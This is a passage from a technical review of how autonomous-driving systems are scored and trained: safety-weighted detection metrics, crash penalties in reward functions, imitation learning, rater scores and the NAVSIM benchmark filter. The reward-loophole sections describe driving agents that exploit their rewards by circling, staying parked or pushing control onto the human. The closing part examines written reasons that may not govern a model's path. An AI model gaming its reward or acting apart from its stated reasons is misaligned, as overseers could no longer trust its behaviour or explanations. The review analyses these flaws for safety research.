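These measures can reverse a comparison based on counts. The detector CenterPoint produced more phantom cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and would have caused 50% more speed loss in total. A third system, BEVFusion, produced less than a tenth as many phantoms as either, but missed more real cars. Some of these differences may arise because all three used the same confidence threshold, although their confidence scores are not comparable.

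Braking demand does not reflect who would get hurt. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the criticality of each object by the likely severity of a collision with it. For pedestrians, it estimates severity from impact speed and age, using a model fitted to real accidents. At 50 km/h, the model gives a 30-year-old about a 3% chance of dying and a 70-year-old about 19%. The worst case counts 16 times and the second worst four times, so that many good detections cannot mask one very bad miss. The age term is reasonable for predicting injury, but it also penalizes a detector less for missing a young adult than for missing a pensioner, which engineers should know before they adopt the measure.

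### A loss that favours the near side

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* brings the same idea into training. Its loss gives every point of the true object a weight:

weight = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

The near side of the object therefore counts more than the far side, and α sets how much more. The score is the weighted overlap divided by the weighted area of the true box plus any part of the predicted box outside it. With α = 0, this is ordinary IoU. Ignoring the truck's width, its scores are:

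| Error | IoU | Weighted score, α = 2 | Weighted score, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck placed 1 metre too near | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Truck placed 1 metre too far away | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

The paper tested the loss on SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that still detects objects as an intermediate step, and left the rest of the training unchanged. With α = 4, the collision rate of the planned paths, averaged over ten training runs, fell by nearly 30%, from 0.111% to 0.078%. The standard detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so the plans became safer even though the detector was slightly worse by that measure. In one scene where another vehicle cut in, the retrained model slowed down earlier. The test used only recorded traffic, and collisions were already rare before the change.

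Earlier simulations give some further support, since a related safety-weighted detection score had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.81 for the standard score. But distance is a crude measure of danger. A parked car beside the road gets the same weights as a vehicle at the same distance directly ahead, and the paper suggests also accounting for time to collision and road layout. Because the loss compares a predicted box with a true one, it also helps little when the detector misses an object entirely.

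### Driving rules as a score for perception

Another method simulates the whole car and penalizes errors according to their consequences. Fan, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning*, connected a detector to a simple braking controller in the driving simulator CARLA. They scored each run on four rules from a rulebook: don't collide, keep enough distance, don't brake unnecessarily, and keep moving when the road is clear. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the controller breaks none of these rules if perception is correct, so they could attribute violations to the detector. They then trained the detector by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries different outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

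In fog, the detector trained on the rules had a total violation score of 129, compared with 479 for one trained only on accuracy. In clear weather, the scores were 76 and 106. The rule-trained detector was also more accurate in clear weather for objects ahead in its own lane (84% compared with 54%), but less accurate for everything else (58% compared with 66%). This is a good trade-off until one of those other objects moves into the lane.

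Rulebooks rank their rules, but Fan and colleagues left out the ranking and added up the violations, so the weight of each violation depended on its units of measurement. Contact at 10 m/s adds 100 points per time step because the rule squares the speed. Driving 10 metres too close to the vehicle in front for one second also adds 100 points, a weighting that probably no one would choose deliberately.

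### Reward functions and the indifference point

Reinforcement learning can also train the driving itself. At each step, a reward function adds points for things such as progress and deducts points for collisions. The network learns to drive in whatever way earns the highest total.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, found a simple way to calculate how much risk a reward function allows. They compare three trips: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it crashes halfway there. If G is the total reward for a trip, the indifference point is the probability of success p at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

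G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Suppose staying parked earns −5 points, a successful trip earns 10 and a crash earns −10. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 10p − 10(1 − p) = −5, which gives p = 0.25. Driving therefore scores better on average whenever more than a quarter of trips succeed, even if all the others end in crashes. The braking threshold came from a similar comparison of expected penalties.

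If a parked car gets no reward, driving scores higher than staying parked only when the number of successful trips per crash exceeds the crash penalty divided by the reward for a successful trip. A designer who wants at least 1,000 successful trips per crash must therefore make the penalty 1,000 times the reward.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and were able to compare the total reward for crashing halfway with the total for staying parked under nine reward functions. Seven gave the crash a higher total, usually because the car had accumulated points for speed or distance before crashing. In the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, the car earned one point per metre and lost 0.00002 points if a collision destroyed it. A car that crashed halfway along a one-kilometre route earned about 501 points, while a parked car earned none.

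The other two reward functions had indifference points of 0.83 and 0.96. Even under the stricter one, driving scored higher than not driving as long as the car went about a kilometre between crashes. By Knox and colleagues' rough estimate, that crash rate is 2,000 times that of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States, and none of the nine reward functions required safer driving than those teenagers'. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the human figures include only crashes reported to police and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, but a factor of 2,000 is large enough to allow for both problems.

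The indifference point is one of eight checks that Knox and colleagues propose. Four of them identify definite faults:

1. The reward includes hints about how to drive, such as points for staying in the middle of the lane, without any safeguard against distorting the goal.
2. It ranks two trips in the opposite order from nearly everyone.
3. It accepts more risk than people do.
4. It contains a loophole that the car can learn to exploit.

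The other four are warning signs:

5. The reward omits an outcome that people care about.
6. It counts the same outcome twice.
7. The designers tuned it by trial and error.
8. The published description is incomplete.

In 13 of the 19 papers, the designers clearly gave the system hints about how to drive. All eight teams that explained their design process had used trial and error, which may be why the penalties were so small. A designer who adjusts the numbers until the car drives well will end up with values that help that algorithm learn, and these may have little to do with how bad a crash is.

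Knox and colleagues suggest using money as a common unit. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a trip is worth $20 to a passenger, that value would justify one death per 580,000 trips. At 10 km a trip, this is one death every 5.8 million km, far worse than human drivers' record. The calculation compares driving only with leaving the car parked. To require at least human-level safety, designers would have to compare it with a human driving the car instead. Definitions of harm differ over the same choice of baseline.

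### Cars that never move

A much larger crash penalty may teach the car to stay parked instead of driving safely. Suppose a successful trip earns 1 point, a crash loses 2,500 and staying parked earns nothing. Early in training, a car that crashes on half its trips averages about −1,250 points a trip. Staying parked therefore scores better than driving, and the car gets no practice while parked.

*DriveMind* (2025) describes two earlier systems that received a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, one of which learned to drive at close to zero speed. This is weak evidence against large penalties, because the systems got no reward for moving, so even a tiny penalty would have made parking the best choice. The paper also describes a more relevant case, in which the reward also counted smooth driving. That reward often produced overly conservative driving because the large safety penalties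 outweighed everything else in it.

Knox and colleagues reply that designers should separate the penalty that reflects a crash's true harm from any temporary help the learner needs. They can start with a network that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A crash does the same harm however good the driver is, even though the penalty that works best for learning depends on the driver's skill. This is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues left it to others to show that it works in practice.

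### Collision costs in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still deduct less for a collision than they give for reaching the goal. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), about crossing intersections, gives 100 points for reaching the goal and deducts 50 for a collision. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) trains simulated road users with 1 point for reaching a goal and a deduction of 0.75 per collision. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), which tests driving in an unfamiliar simulated town, however, gives 200 points for reaching the goal and deducts 500 per collision.

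*NoRD* (2026), a vision-language-action model, uses a standard formula called the PDM score to grade short plans rather than whole trips:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area, so either mistake can reduce the whole score to 0. TTC measures whether the car keeps a safe time to collision, C measures comfort and EP measures progress. A perfect plan scores 1. A plan to stand still in a safe place loses only the points for progress and scores 7/12.

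The table shows the results of the indifference check for these rewards. Apart from the PDM score, the calculation includes only the one-off rewards for arriving and crashing, and assumes that a crash ends the trip and a parked car earns nothing.

| Task | Success | Crash | Parked | Indifference point p | Successes needed per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban driving, hitting a vehicle | 25 | −10 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.4 |
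| Crossing intersections | 100 | −50 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Urban driving, hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 25 | −15 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.6 |
| Simulated road users | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Short plans with the PDM score | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.4 |
| Unfamiliar town | 200 | −500 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.5 |

On this simplified calculation, all of them are more lenient than the two strictest rewards in the 2021 study, which required about 5 and 25 successes per crash. Cornelisse and colleagues cite an estimate of one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco. If each trip were 10 km, matching that rate would require a crash penalty about 2,500 times as large as the reward for arriving.

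Points awarded or deducted during the drive can change these results. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, a stationary car loses at least 5 points at every control step for being below the target speed, so standing still for 100 steps loses as many points as a collision. Cornelisse and colleagues let cars continue after a crash, and a car that hits something once and then reaches its goal earns 0.25 points, more than it would by staying put.

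The choice of units can change how much a fixed penalty matters. *CaRL* (2025) rewards the percentage of the route completed, reduced for poor driving, and deducts 1 for a collision. If the whole route is worth 100 points, a car that crashes halfway earns up to 49. If the route is worth 1 point, the same crash earns at most −0.5. *CaRL* also deducts 1 for running a red light, so it penalizes hitting a pedestrian no more than running a red light at an empty intersection.

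### Why lenient rewards can still produce careful driving

The trained cars crash far less often than these rewards would allow. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests on new scenarios, an average of 0.44% of the simulated road users collided. That is about one crash every 30 minutes, which is poor by human standards but far less than one crash for every success. A car that can both arrive and avoid a collision earns the most by doing both, however small the penalty. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) reports that its car learned to drive safely with no collision penalty, as long as a crash stopped it from earning more reward. Losing that future reward was enough to deter crashes when combined with a reward that already encouraged avoiding risks.

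The size of the penalty matters when the safer action reduces the reward. Suppose the car receives the reward of 25 for arriving and −15 for hitting a pedestrian, and waiting for a clearer view loses 0.5 points. If q is the probability that driving on will hit someone, driving on has an expected reward of 25 − 40q and waiting earns 24.5. The car should drive on whenever q is below 1.25%. This limit is far stricter than the one from the comparison with a parked car, because waiting loses much less reward than cancelling the trip. But it is still more than ten times the 0.1% threshold for braking when a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop.

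The same reward deducts 15 points for leaving the road, 15 for hitting a cyclist, and fewer for hitting another vehicle. The one-off rewards therefore give the car no reason to swerve onto an empty verge rather than hit a cyclist. Some training methods limit risk separately from the reward, which could make the car more careful than these penalties alone would.

A low crash rate in training also depends on the traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play, in which copies of the same network drive among each other. Planners trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions among such copies, but they caused more in traffic that followed a different driving model, even after 100 billion steps of experience. A car is also more likely to have to choose between arriving on time and staying safe in unfamiliar traffic, so a low crash rate among copies of itself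 is weak evidence that the penalty was high enough.

Some newer rewards address points piling up before a crash. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, it gets −5 instead of whatever it would have earned in that stretch. *CARE-Drive* (2026) starts from the PDM score and adds a reward for progress that depends on the plan being safe. Neither a crash nor a stationary car can earn this extra reward, so success becomes more valuable compared with standing still, and the number of successes needed per crash falls below 1.4. The extra reward raised the average score by only 0.1 points, to 88.84 out of 100, and doubling it removed the gain.

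In other recent systems, the collision penalty is adjustable. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each simulated car 0.25 points for every waypoint it reaches and deduct C × (1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. Each car gets a random C between 0 and 1, which the network receives as an input, so that the traffic includes both cautious and reckless drivers. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also varies its reward settings during training and fixes them when the trained network drives. *CounterPlay* (2026) also uses one fixed setting at deployment to select a driving style.

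This lets an engineer adjust error tolerance without retraining, and a regulator could ask to see the setting. But a network can be expected to respond sensibly only to settings like those it trained on. In the version by Sisask et al., the penalty for a collision at 10 m/s never exceeds 2 points, the value of eight waypoints, apart from the future rewards a car loses if the crash ends its drive. Raising the setting to 1,000 would therefore not make the car 1,000 times as careful.

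### Loopholes

A loophole is a way to earn a high reward by doing something the designers did not want. The classic example is a car that drives in circles to keep collecting points for progress. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision. This reward could encourage a car to stay parked, because a parked car can collect the bonus for as long as the simulation lasts.

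Newer scoring methods have subtler loopholes. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found two in a score that compares a planned trajectory with up to three trajectories that people have rated. The score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so it ignores the path between those times. It also counts only the rated trajectory that gives the best result, so a model can learn to aim for the easiest one. The paper's training reward instead checks the position every second and combines the rated trajectories using fixed weights that the model cannot influence. The official evaluation still uses the original score.

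To test for a loophole, Knox and colleagues suggest changing a drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the total rewards of the two versions. Suppose one car passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone, and an otherwise identical car waits for 30 seconds. If the reward includes points for progress or a penalty for time, but no penalty for passing a stop arm, the car that breaks the law scores at least as high as the one that waits, and usually higher. As with rulebooks, though, designers have to think of school buses before they can test for this.

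## Learning acceptable driving from human drivers and raters

Most drivers know to stop for a school bus without an engineer defining a penalty for passing it. Engineers can try to use such knowledge by training a network to copy human drivers or by asking people to score the network's plans. They can also excuse a plan that breaks a rule if a human driver broke the same rule in the same place.

### Copying drivers

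Imitation learning trains a network on recorded drives. The network receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and predicts the car's path for the next few seconds. Training reduces the distance between the predicted path and the path the car took. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the two paths at matching times.

A network trained this way can pick up habits that nobody thought to specify, such as giving a wobbling cyclist more room. But ADE treats all deviations of the same size alike. If the driver passed the cyclist with 1.5 metres to spare, a path one metre closer has the same error as a path one metre further away. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that a path near the recorded one may still cause a collision, while a path far from it may be perfectly good.

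Copying also goes wrong when good drivers respond differently to the same situation. If half of them pass an object in the road on the left and half on the right, the path with the smallest average squared error goes straight through the object. *CLOVER* avoids this by proposing 64 paths and choosing between them with a learned scorer. Adding rule-checked alternatives to the recorded path during training raised its PDM score from 93.7 to 94.1 out of 100, and the full method reached 94.5. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) also trains on scored alternatives, and acknowledges that their validity depends on the program that scores them. With this kind of training, the standard for acceptable driving again comes largely from written rules.

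Recorded drivers also rarely get into trouble, so a network trained on their driving sees few examples of how to recover. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tested an established planner on computer-generated views of real roads. It scored 61.0 when it started where the human driver had been, but 44.2 when it started from other nearby positions. The accuracy of its road map hardly changed, so the unfamiliar positions probably caused most of the drop.

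One remedy is to let a person correct the network while it drives. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, had people watch a simulated car and take the wheel when they disliked what it was doing. The network learned to assign a higher value to the human's action than to its own. Without a penalty for each takeover, it could learn to steer off the road so that the human would do the driving. People also react late, so the penalty sometimes fell on a correct action that was already bringing the car out of danger. Li and colleagues therefore made the penalty small when the car's action resembled the human's.

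None of this removes the drivers' own faults. If they habitually drive too fast past a school, the network learns that this speed is correct. Common measures may miss such faults. The PDM score, for example, does not check speed limits. Human drivers score 94.8 on this benchmark and lose points almost entirely for slow progress. *CLOVER* scores almost the same, at 94.5, even though it loses about one point in 100 for at-fault collisions and another for leaving the road, where the humans lose none. It makes up for these losses by driving further in the time available.

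### The smallest safe change

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, do not assume that human trajectories are correct. They run a trained vision-language-action model on its training scenes and collect the plans that cause a collision or leave the road. The simulator gives a short diagnosis of each failure, such as when the collision happened and with what.

The program then searches for a correction in a bank of human trajectories from many different scenes. It tests each one in the scene where the plan failed, starting with those most similar to the failed plan, and chooses the first that avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision. If the failed plan was a reasonable overtaking manoeuvre that clipped a kerb, the correction will probably be a slightly wider manoeuvre, even if the human driver in that scene waited.

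The model learns to diagnose and correct the failed plan when it is shown that plan. On the road, it only plans a path.

| Training | PDM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.7 |
| Failures corrected with the human driver's path | 88.2 |
| Failures corrected with the smallest safe change, no diagnosis | 88.3 |
| Failures corrected with the smallest safe change, with diagnosis | 88.6 |
| The same, followed by reinforcement learning | 91.7 |

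The corrections scored slightly lower than the human paths (95.4 against 95.8 on average), so better examples do not explain the model's improvement. Sun and colleagues think replacing a whole plan with the human's also changes the parts that were fine. But training on the corrections instead of the human paths raised the model's score by only 0.4 points, and that gain shrank to 0.1 after reinforcement learning (91.7 against 91.6).

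Although the two versions' total scores barely differ, the one corrected with human paths makes more progress (89.0 against 87.2), while the one corrected with the smallest changes loses about a third fewer points to at-fault collisions. Someone who cares mainly about collisions would choose the second version.

Most of the improvement in *RefineDrive* came from reinforcement learning with a hand-written reward. The reward gives every unsafe plan between 0 and 1 points and every safe plan between 2 and 2.75, so no amount of progress can compensate for a collision. People supplied the possible corrections, but written rules determined which were acceptable.

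### Asking experts to score plans

Human ratings can cover driving that nobody has written rules for. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 rare driving scenes for outside researchers. Software searched the company's driving logs for unusual events, and people discarded the ordinary scenes. In one batch of 6.4 million miles, about 0.03% remained after both steps. The criteria include construction closures, people directing traffic and flooded roads, all of which caused trouble for Waymo's own cars in 2026, but school buses are not listed.

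For each scene, a labeller watches the video and picks the moment when the critical event becomes visible. A model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to about a dozen varied ones. Raters choose three of these, at least one of which must be good driving, and score each from 0 to 10.

Each trajectory starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can deduct more when a trajectory has several faults. The scores therefore reflect human judgement guided by a written scale.

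A new model will rarely propose exactly one of the three rated trajectories. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) therefore gives it credit for coming close. It compares positions at 3 and 5 seconds, and for each rated trajectory with score s it calculates

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0)

Here m is the sideways or lengthwise error divided by its tolerance, whichever ratio is larger. At speeds above 11 m/s (40 km/h), the sideways tolerance is 1 metre at 3 seconds and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds, and the lengthwise tolerances are four times as large. At walking pace, all four tolerances are halved. A plan within tolerance (m no greater than 1) gets the full score s, and each increase of 1 in m beyond that divides the score by ten. The RFS takes the best result among the three rated trajectories at each time, averages the two times, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

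Suppose raters gave 10 points to a trajectory that passes a cyclist at a distance of 1.5 metres after 3 seconds, and the other two rated trajectories are far from it. The table shows plans that differ from this trajectory only in their sideways position at 3 seconds.

| Sideways error at 3 seconds | Gap to the cyclist | Score at 3 seconds | Final RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 m | 10 | 10 |
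| 0.9 m towards the cyclist | 0.6 m | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 m towards the cyclist | 0.3 m | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 m towards the cyclist | 0 | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| 1.5 m away from the cyclist | 3.0 m | 3.2 | 6.6 |

A plan that hits the cyclist gets the same score as one that gives the cyclist twice as much room, and a very close pass gets the maximum score. The RFS has the same weakness as ADE because it still measures distance from an example. Xu and colleagues did not check for collisions directly because that requires the position of everything in the scene, which is hard to record for something like a flock of birds. But for cyclists and cars, a collision check could be added to the ratings without losing anything.

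The RFS ranks models differently from ADE. Among 19 models submitted to Waymo's public leaderboard, the two measures were only mildly related. WayNet had one of the best distance errors but a lower RFS than most, while HMVLM had a worse distance error than many but came near the top on RFS. Even two measures based on closeness can rank different models first. *Action Emergence from Streaming Intent* (2026) reports an RFS of 7.96 for its model and 7.91 for a rival, RAP, but RAP's plans fell within tolerance more often than any other model's.

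It is less clear that a higher RFS means better driving. Xu and colleagues checked that the score rose from 7.14 to 7.39 as they gave a model training on rare scenes, more cameras and several attempts at each plan. That is reassuring, but asking new raters which model's plans they prefer would be a direct test.

### Training on preferences

Researchers soon used the ratings for training as well as for testing. *Poutine* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to fewer than 500 rated moments, with the RFS as the reward, and won Waymo's 2025 challenge with a score of 7.99. A similar model, AutoVLA, was rewarded for staying close to the recorded path instead and scored 7.56. Xu and colleagues think the choice of reward is the main reason *Poutine* gained more from reinforcement learning, although the two models also learned from different data.

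Another method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. *DriveDPO* (2025) gives the loss as

loss = −log σ(β × (log r_preferred − log r_rejected))

where r is the probability the model now gives a trajectory divided by the probability it gave before this training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the pair counts. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred trajectory and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.22 with β = 1. The loss depends only on which trajectory won. A pair in which the loser brakes too sharply has the same loss as one in which the loser hits a child, unless engineers give the second pair more weight.

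*VL-DPO* (2026) compared several versions of this training. Copying the top-rated trajectory gave an RFS of about 7.85, and adding preference pairs from the human ratings raised it to about 8.0. Preferences from a vision-language model worked better still. Three rated trajectories give only three pairs per scene, while the model could provide up to 11, and the paper suggests that human ratings are also noisy. Using the model is a practical way to supplement a small set of ratings, but it makes the standard for acceptable driving increasingly dependent on another AI model.

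By October 2026 the best published score on Waymo's hidden test was 8.135, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026). The next ten methods scored between 7.84 and 8.08, a spread much smaller than the one point a rater deducts for unnecessary braking. The recorded driving seems to score only a little higher than these models. On the scenes with public ratings, an early version of *Poutine* scored 8.12, nearly matching the recorded driving. A model that drives as the logged cars did therefore has little room to improve on this benchmark, and one that scores higher than they did may only have learned what the raters tolerate. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns of this kind of overfitting and says that preference learning cannot yet replace tests in which the car's actions affect what happens next.

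### Disagreement, hindsight and severe harm

In the Reasonable Crowd data used to test ranked rules, an individual rater agreed with the overall preference about 84% of the time. If that figure applied to each of the three pairs in a scene, and the errors were independent, at least one pair would be ranked incorrectly in 41% of scenes. Waymo's raters are trained and deliberately choose trajectories of different quality, so their error rate is probably lower. Some disagreement is also not error, since one person may think a driver should wait behind a cyclist while another thinks a slow, wide pass is fine.

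Hindsight is a more serious problem. Waymo's raters can move back and forth through the recording and see how each trajectory would have fitted with what other road users did next. This helps them spot a collision that a still image would hide. But the car has to choose before it knows the outcome, and because risky choices usually end well, hindsight can make them look acceptable.

Suppose a car approaches a parked van that could be hiding a child. If no child appears, a rater may deduct one point from the plan that slowed down, for unnecessary braking. If a child does appear, the rater deducts two points from the plan that kept its speed. The formula for when to brake then gives a threshold of 1/(1 + 2), so a car that maximises its average rating should slow down only if the chance of a child exceeds 33%. Even if the rater deducted all 10 points for keeping speed, the threshold would be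 9%. Because the RFS never falls below 4, a plan can lose at most 6 points, which raises the threshold to 14%. If hitting someone is 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the threshold should be 0.1%.

Careful raters can avoid this by judging what the driver could have known. They could deduct points for passing the van at full speed, even though nobody was there, because the driver should have slowed down. To make this easier, Waymo could hide the rest of the recording until the rater has given a first score. The company would then learn how often knowing the outcome changes the rating.

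A ten-point scale would still be too short for severe harm, because raters can't use it to show that one outcome is 1,000 times as bad as another. The data also contain too few severe outcomes for a model to infer this from the scores. Only 479 scenes have public ratings, about 44 for each of the dataset's 11 categories. Ratings are much better suited to questions like how much room to give a double-parked truck, where good drivers differ and a mistake is rarely fatal. For severe harm, engineers need a separate limit that no number of good ratings can offset, like the one *RefineDrive* has for collisions.

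### Forgiving what a human driver also did

Human driving can also decide when a rule should not apply. NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark that scores four-second plans on recorded scenes. Its second version, which Cao and colleagues introduced, extends the PDM score:

score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The new factors are DDC, which measures whether the car drives in the correct direction, and TLC, which measures whether it obeys traffic lights. LK measures lane keeping. HC measures whether the planned motion follows smoothly from the car's past motion, and EC measures whether the motion stays smooth from one plan to the next.

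A car that passes a double-parked truck on the wrong side of the road can get 0 for DDC and therefore 0 overall. To prevent this, Cao and colleagues added a filter that gives a plan full marks for a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. The filter handles exceptions without anyone having to list them, and it keeps planners from losing marks because of mistakes in the map, such as a misplaced lane boundary. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Code WAM* that the filter leaves out EC and applies only to the original recorded scenes, since no human drove in the computer-generated ones.

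The filter does not account for why the human broke the rule. If a driver ran a red light through inattention, the filter also removes the penalty for every plan that runs it. If a driver briefly crossed the centre line to pass a truck, the filter also removes the penalty for a plan that stays on the wrong side long after the truck. That plan would normally still lose points if it caused a collision, but *WA-JEPA* (2026) lists at-fault collisions among the penalties the filter can remove. Cao and colleagues themselves warn that human driving is not always a gold standard for safety.

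The filter has a large effect on scores. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates results from before and after the benchmark's maintainers corrected the filter. In Ang and colleagues' comparison, the planners' driving did not change, but the correction raised *CLOVER*'s score from 87.2 to 90.4 and two other planners' scores by 3.4 and 2.0 points.

### The planner that ignored traffic

Wei, Yu and colleagues audited this scoring method in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (August 2026). They wrote a deliberately bad planner called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users or the route. On 12,146 scenes, it scored 79.6, while a replay of the human drivers' actions scored 74.0.

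The problem came from the simulator, NAVSIM, which discards the planned speeds before scoring a plan and recalculates them from the positions. With certain versions of the underlying mathematical software, this calculation became unstable and produced impossible speeds, which put the simulated car kilometres from the road within four seconds.

The human driver's path went through the same calculation, so the simulated human also left the road. The filter therefore treated leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and leaving the lane as things a human driver had done, and waived the penalties for them in almost every scene. The ranking then depended on the remaining items, such as collisions. Ignore-All lost fewer points on these than the human replay did, probably because its simulated car was usually even further from traffic.

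Wei and colleagues separated the two causes by changing one at a time.

| Speed calculation | Filter | Human replay | Ignore-All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable | On | 74.0 | 79.6 |
| Unstable | Off | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bypassed | On | 88.9 | 13.3 |

The unstable calculation was the direct cause, but the filter hid the fault by making the scores plausible. Without the filter, everyone would have scored zero, and any researcher would have noticed that something was broken. Measuring plain distance from the human path would have exposed Ignore-All at once. In scenes with a slower car close ahead, it was off by 7.6 metres on average, compared with 0.5 metres for a trained planner.

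The audit does not show that published rankings are wrong. It covers one combination of software versions and only the simpler form of the benchmark, which leaves out the computer-generated scenes. When Wei and colleagues rescored one planner's published output on the full benchmark, they got 41.74 with stable software versions and 0.0 with unstable ones. The reported score was 41.7, so it was evidently sound. Most papers' scores can't be checked this way because authors rarely state which versions they used.

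Wei and colleagues recommend keeping a planner like Ignore-All as a routine test and reporting how often the filter removes a penalty. That rate alone would have revealed the problem here, because an exception should not apply in more than 99% of scenes. They do not recommend removing the filter, since without it even good human driving can score zero in busy scenes. A narrower version could forgive a plan only if it broke the rule at about the same place and for about as long as the human did.

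### Whose judgement counts

Each of these methods lets particular people decide what counts as acceptable driving. In imitation, the people who drove the recorded cars decide, and in NAVSIM's filter, a single driver decides for each scene. Some of Waymo's recordings come from cars that were driving themselves, so a network that copies them learns partly from earlier software. In the ratings, Waymo's trained raters and the people who wrote their instructions decide. A company that wanted brisker robotaxis could deduct two points instead of one for unnecessary braking, and the same raters would produce a different standard.

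People outside the car have no say in what counts as acceptable driving. A passenger may be happy with a pass that frightens a cyclist, and road workers probably have strong views on how fast a car should approach their cones. The blame experiments and safety surveys asked the general public about crashes and death rates, not about how closely a car should pass.

Waymo or a regulator could ask cyclists, passengers and road workers to rate the same trajectories, then publish each group's scores separately. An average would hide disagreement between the groups, which is the most useful result. If passengers give a close pass 9 points and cyclists give it 3, it averages 6, the same as a plan that everyone gives a 6. Somebody would still have to decide how to weight each group's scores, and there is a good case for giving more weight to the people who would be hurt.

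## Whether driving models grasp why an error matters

Human raters can judge only the scenes they are shown, whereas a car that grasped why an error matters could judge new scenes for itself. Some recent models seem to offer this, because they write down a reason before they plan a path. They often meet the weakest of the three standards for understanding, which is avoiding errors in familiar cases. For example, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that on recorded city driving, a model called UniDrive-VLA planned three-second paths that were on average only 0.68 metres from the human driver's. But that accuracy doesn't show that the model would brake for the right reason in a new scene, or that its stated reason affected the path.

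### How a model produces a reason and a path

A vision-language-action model receives camera images, the car's recent motion and usually an instruction such as "turn left". It first writes a reason c, one word fragment at a time, with probability p(c | x), where x is everything the model receives. It then produces a trajectory a with probability p(a | c, x).

The path can depend on both the reason, c, and the images and car's motion, x, so it may not follow from the reason. During training, x usually contains enough information to predict the path, so a model can learn to do so without using the reason. The model also learns to write reasons from examples, so it may give the reason that usually accompanies similar scenes even if it is false for the current one.

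How closely a model's path is linked to its stated reason depends partly on the design. AutoVLA writes its reason first and then its path as a series of coded movements, much as if it were continuing the text. Nvidia's Alpamayo family, which began with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), writes its reason as a single sentence. A separate generator then turns random noise into a 6.4-second path, using both the images and the model's internal record of the sentence. ORION answers several questions about the scene and compresses the result into one internal signal for its planner, so the planner never receives the words.

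### Rewriting the reason

Researchers can test whether a driving model's written reason affects its path by changing the reason and leaving the scene alone. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In one test, a language model rewrote the reason to give a different decision, such as nudging right around a truck instead of left. In another, they deleted the reason. Any change of wording can alter a network's output, so they subtracted the shift in the path caused by a harmless paraphrase. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

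| Model | Reason deleted | Decision changed | Cameras blanked | Changed decision as a share of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m | None |
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 10% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 15% |
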